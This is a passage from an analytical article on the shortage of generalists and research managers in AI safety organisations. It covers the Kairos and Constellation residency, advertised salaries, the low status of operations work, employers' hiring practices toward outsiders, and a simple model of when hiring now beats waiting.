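Kairos and Constellation responded to the shortage with the Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley that ran from 15 June to 28 August 2026. They planned for 15 to 30 residents. The Effective Altruism opportunities board listed a stipend of $6,000 a month, plus housing, travel and project budgets. MATS's stipend works out at about $6,900 a month, so a newcomer who chooses the residency over a research fellowship gives up little income.

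Residents spent the first few weeks pitching projects and meeting people in the field, and the rest of the residency carrying the projects out. Experienced generalists from organisations such as Redwood Research and METR advised them. Some residents could continue for another three months. The residency gives them a piece of finished work and people who can vouch for them, both of which Kairos and Constellation say generalists lack.

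*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first cohort's projects. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons, a directory where organisations can share information about promising applicants, with the applicants' consent. At least two residents worked as chiefs of staff, a job that AIS Hiring Snapshot counts as senior. Others recruited staff, ran events or supported university groups.

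Joe Hajj's project was the closest to Kidd's concern. Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety and found that new managers typically get no training. They learn by trial and error, or look for advice when something goes wrong. He designed a curriculum from the interviews and began testing it in workshops. If the curriculum works, organisations could turn more of their own researchers into competent managers and depend less on finding people who are already skilled at both research and management.

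Few of the other projects resembled research management or technical program management, so the residency may relieve the shortage of generalists without producing many Amplifiers of the kind technical teams want.

It is too early to judge the results. Kairos and Constellation hoped to place most residents seeking jobs in full-time posts by August 2027, 12 months after the end of the programme. In *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety* (2026), Kairos called the first cohort successful and advertised for someone to lead a more ambitious version, but gave no placement figures. The $50M came from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, and is meant to last two years.

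Kairos also reported that other organisations had started programmes for generalists since April, and that many more people were moving from research into generalist work. One new programme is Gen Stream, a one-week course in London for student organisers and people changing careers. If enough people move, the shortage could shrink before the date in Kidd's forecast.

Kairos used to estimate that its most promising participants took one to three years to have an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. This counts only slightly against Kidd's claim that good managers take a long time to develop, because the estimate covers a select group, such as the top tenth of SPAR's participants, most of whom are training to do research. Kairos thinks the main reason for the change is that people feel more urgency, so that some drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. Urgency can lead people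 to enter the field sooner, but they still have to learn how to handle a failing project.

### Status and pay

In a January 2026 post that drew on its conversation with Kidd, 80,000 Hours said research managers are scarce partly because some people who could manage researchers would rather be researchers. Its later career guide adds a little independent support, citing an expert who said that good programme managers are much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates are interested.

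Low status probably contributes to the shortage. Kidd told Haimes that when members of his staff said at one AI safety office that they worked in operations, they saw people's faces fall. Haimes had heard a similar story. Kidd partly blamed podcasts that interview only researchers. Haimes, who hosts one, said researchers are easier to interview because a new paper gives the episode its theme.

Even people trying to recruit research managers appeal to the prestige of research. In May 2026, *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* urged researchers without a permanent job to spend three months as a research manager. The writer, who had managed six research groups on the MARS fellowship, argued that the job could speed up a research career. A manager with five groups sees five mentors' methods and mistakes in three months, whereas a researcher would need more than a year to work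 on five projects. The manager also meets five potential employers or referees.

The writer acknowledges presenting only one side. Managers do not advance their own research, may lose momentum on existing projects and can find the work emotionally tiring. The writer advises people to publish a first paper as lead author before trying management. The post cites Kidd as evidence that the field needs research managers, so it adds no new evidence of a shortage.

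Pay is harder to assess. Kidd said that the market pays much less for operations than for technical work, and that MATS follows the market. Management salaries in the field are not low, though.

| Post | Employer | Advertised pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Research manager | MATS, Berkeley | $130,000–$180,000 |
| Senior research manager | MATS, Berkeley | Up to $200,000 |
| Generalist | Kairos | $105,000–$145,000, or up to $200,000 in the Bay Area |
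| Head of a programme, or program manager | Kairos | $140,000–$195,000, or up to $270,000 in the Bay Area |
| Technical program manager, alignment | Anthropic | $210,000–$290,000 |

By these figures, a generalist at Kairos in the Bay Area can earn as much as a senior research manager at MATS. As Kairos spends its $50 million, it will probably compete with MATS for some of the same people. The figures don't include what the same employers pay researchers.

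Employers already get hundreds of applications, so raising pay just to attract more would not help much. Higher pay could, however, attract experienced managers, who can often earn more elsewhere, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and persuade some researchers to switch to management. Some employers pay for referrals instead. A fellowship organiser's advertisement, Built In's *Research Manager, AI Safety*, offers $5,000 to anyone who refers a successful candidate. This suggests that hiring is difficult and that the field relies heavily on personal contacts.

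### Experienced people from outside the field

The general labour market has plenty of people who can manage. In 2024, yams and colleagues noted that much business training teaches the skills of an Amplifier, and that these skills transfer fairly well between fields. An Iterator from outside the field might need six months or more to learn the subject, but organisations often successfully hired Amplifiers who knew little about AI safety. Yams and colleagues also found, however, that too few Amplifiers were arriving from other fields, and too few researchers were moving into management, to meet demand.

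MATS's hiring is consistent with this. It recently hired 2 to 3 per cent of applicants for operations jobs, which could mean that most were unsuitable or that it had few posts. Kidd's comments suggest the latter, since he saw no lack of qualified people for operations. MATS's fellowship accepted about 5.5 per cent of applicants for summer 2026, so the operations jobs were harder to get.

Employers can create a shortage by asking for several things at once. Suppose 300 people apply for a post, and one in five is competent enough, one in five is committed enough and one in five knows the field well enough. If these qualities are unrelated, only 300 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 2.4 applicants have all three, which is within the range that Kairos and Constellation report. An employer willing to teach new staff about the field would have 12 candidates. But committed people are more likely to know the field,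 so dropping the knowledge requirement would add fewer candidates than this calculation suggests.

Whether employers should drop the requirement for AI safety knowledge depends on the job. Kairos and Constellation think that finance, legal and personnel staff need little of it, but that program managers need enough to spot opportunities an outsider would miss. 80,000 Hours says such knowledge matters in senior staff because they make decisions about priorities, work better in an organisation whose mission they believe in, and have busy colleagues with little time to teach them. It adds that employers usually ask for less knowledge when a job is well defined, such as setting up a personnel system.

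Critics blame employers for much of the problem. According to *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA*, many organisations fail to hire experienced people, even for work they consider very important, because they want managers who already belong to effective altruism (EA), the movement from which much of the field grew. An older post, *Senior EA ops roles*, argues that experienced managers also stay away because they expect young leaders with technical backgrounds to ignore their advice.

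*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews from summer 2026 with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the employers' side. The professionals averaged 15 years of experience, in areas such as government, law, technology and consulting. One applied for a job managing a small team and went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests and a work trial. Others saw advertisements that combined several different jobs or used titles that mean something else in other industries.

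Some employers also seem to test whether candidates belong to the community. Five of the seven people on the employers' side described questions that were supposed to be about values but measured familiarity with the community, such as its events, programmes and vocabulary. A manager who cares about AI risk could fail because they have never been to the events, and a good outsider could fail because the interviewer has never heard of their previous employers.

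One organisation found that outside candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled by setting priorities and showing independent judgement. Most of the professionals volunteered after reading an earlier article about how hard it is to get in, so people who entered easily are probably underrepresented.

Other employers have had good experiences with outsiders. One told the interviewers that each hiring round brought at least 20 people who seemed ready for the next stage. That doesn't sound like an extreme shortage, though passing a first screening is much easier than meeting every requirement. BlueDot found that employers would accept an excellent record on similar projects elsewhere if the candidate clearly cared about AI risk. According to Luma's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, Joping Chai, the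 people and operations manager at Apollo Research, came from outside the community after working in consulting, e-commerce and Singapore's civil service.

AI has made suitable outsiders harder to find. Recruiters told the interviewers about CVs that matched a job too perfectly to be genuine and applicants who could not discuss the experience they had listed. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Spending five minutes on each would take 56 hours, while spending 30 seconds would take less than six. An employer without time to read them all carefully will naturally prefer somebody a colleague knows.

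However, personal contacts miss good people. *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* reports that about half of the people hired through the searches 80,000 Hours runs for employers were not already in its database. Talent Commons might help by making more candidates visible, but a directory of people from AI safety programmes won't include a hospital manager who has never applied to one.

The cause of the shortage probably differs between jobs. For people managers and most operations staff, employers' requirements and hiring methods seem to explain much of it, since the skills they need are common elsewhere. Research managers are more likely to be truly scarce, because the people who know how experiments go wrong mostly want to run experiments. But other industries do have suitable people. MATS invites applications from experienced team managers and from engineering product and project managers,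 and someone who has supervised laboratory scientists might also do well.

### When it pays to wait

Several of the professionals had met employers who would rather leave a job unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person. A commenter with experience in financial services replied that firms in his industry accept occasional bad hires as a normal part of business and consider an unfilled job the bigger risk.

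A simple model helps to show who is right. Suppose that a good manager adds one unit of value a month, and that a bad one destroys one unit a month for four months before leaving. The employer can hire a promising candidate now or spend six more months finding someone who is certain to be good. If the candidate turns out well, hiring now gains six units. If not, the employer loses four units to the bad manager and four more because the search starts four months late. With p as the chance that the candidate is good, hiring now is better when

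6p > 8(1 − p),

which means when p is above 8/14, or 57 per cent.

| Further months of searching | Monthly harm from a bad manager | Chance of success needed to hire now |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 unit | 57% |
| 12 | 1 unit | 40% |
| 6 | 3 units | 73% |
| 12 | 3 units | 57% |

An employer has more reason to take a chance on a candidate when the search is likely to take longer. Caution makes sense when hiring a chief operating officer, who can damage a whole organisation, but much less when hiring a research manager with six fellows and no power over the research direction. A three-month contract reduces the risk further, because an unsuitable manager leaves when the cohort does.
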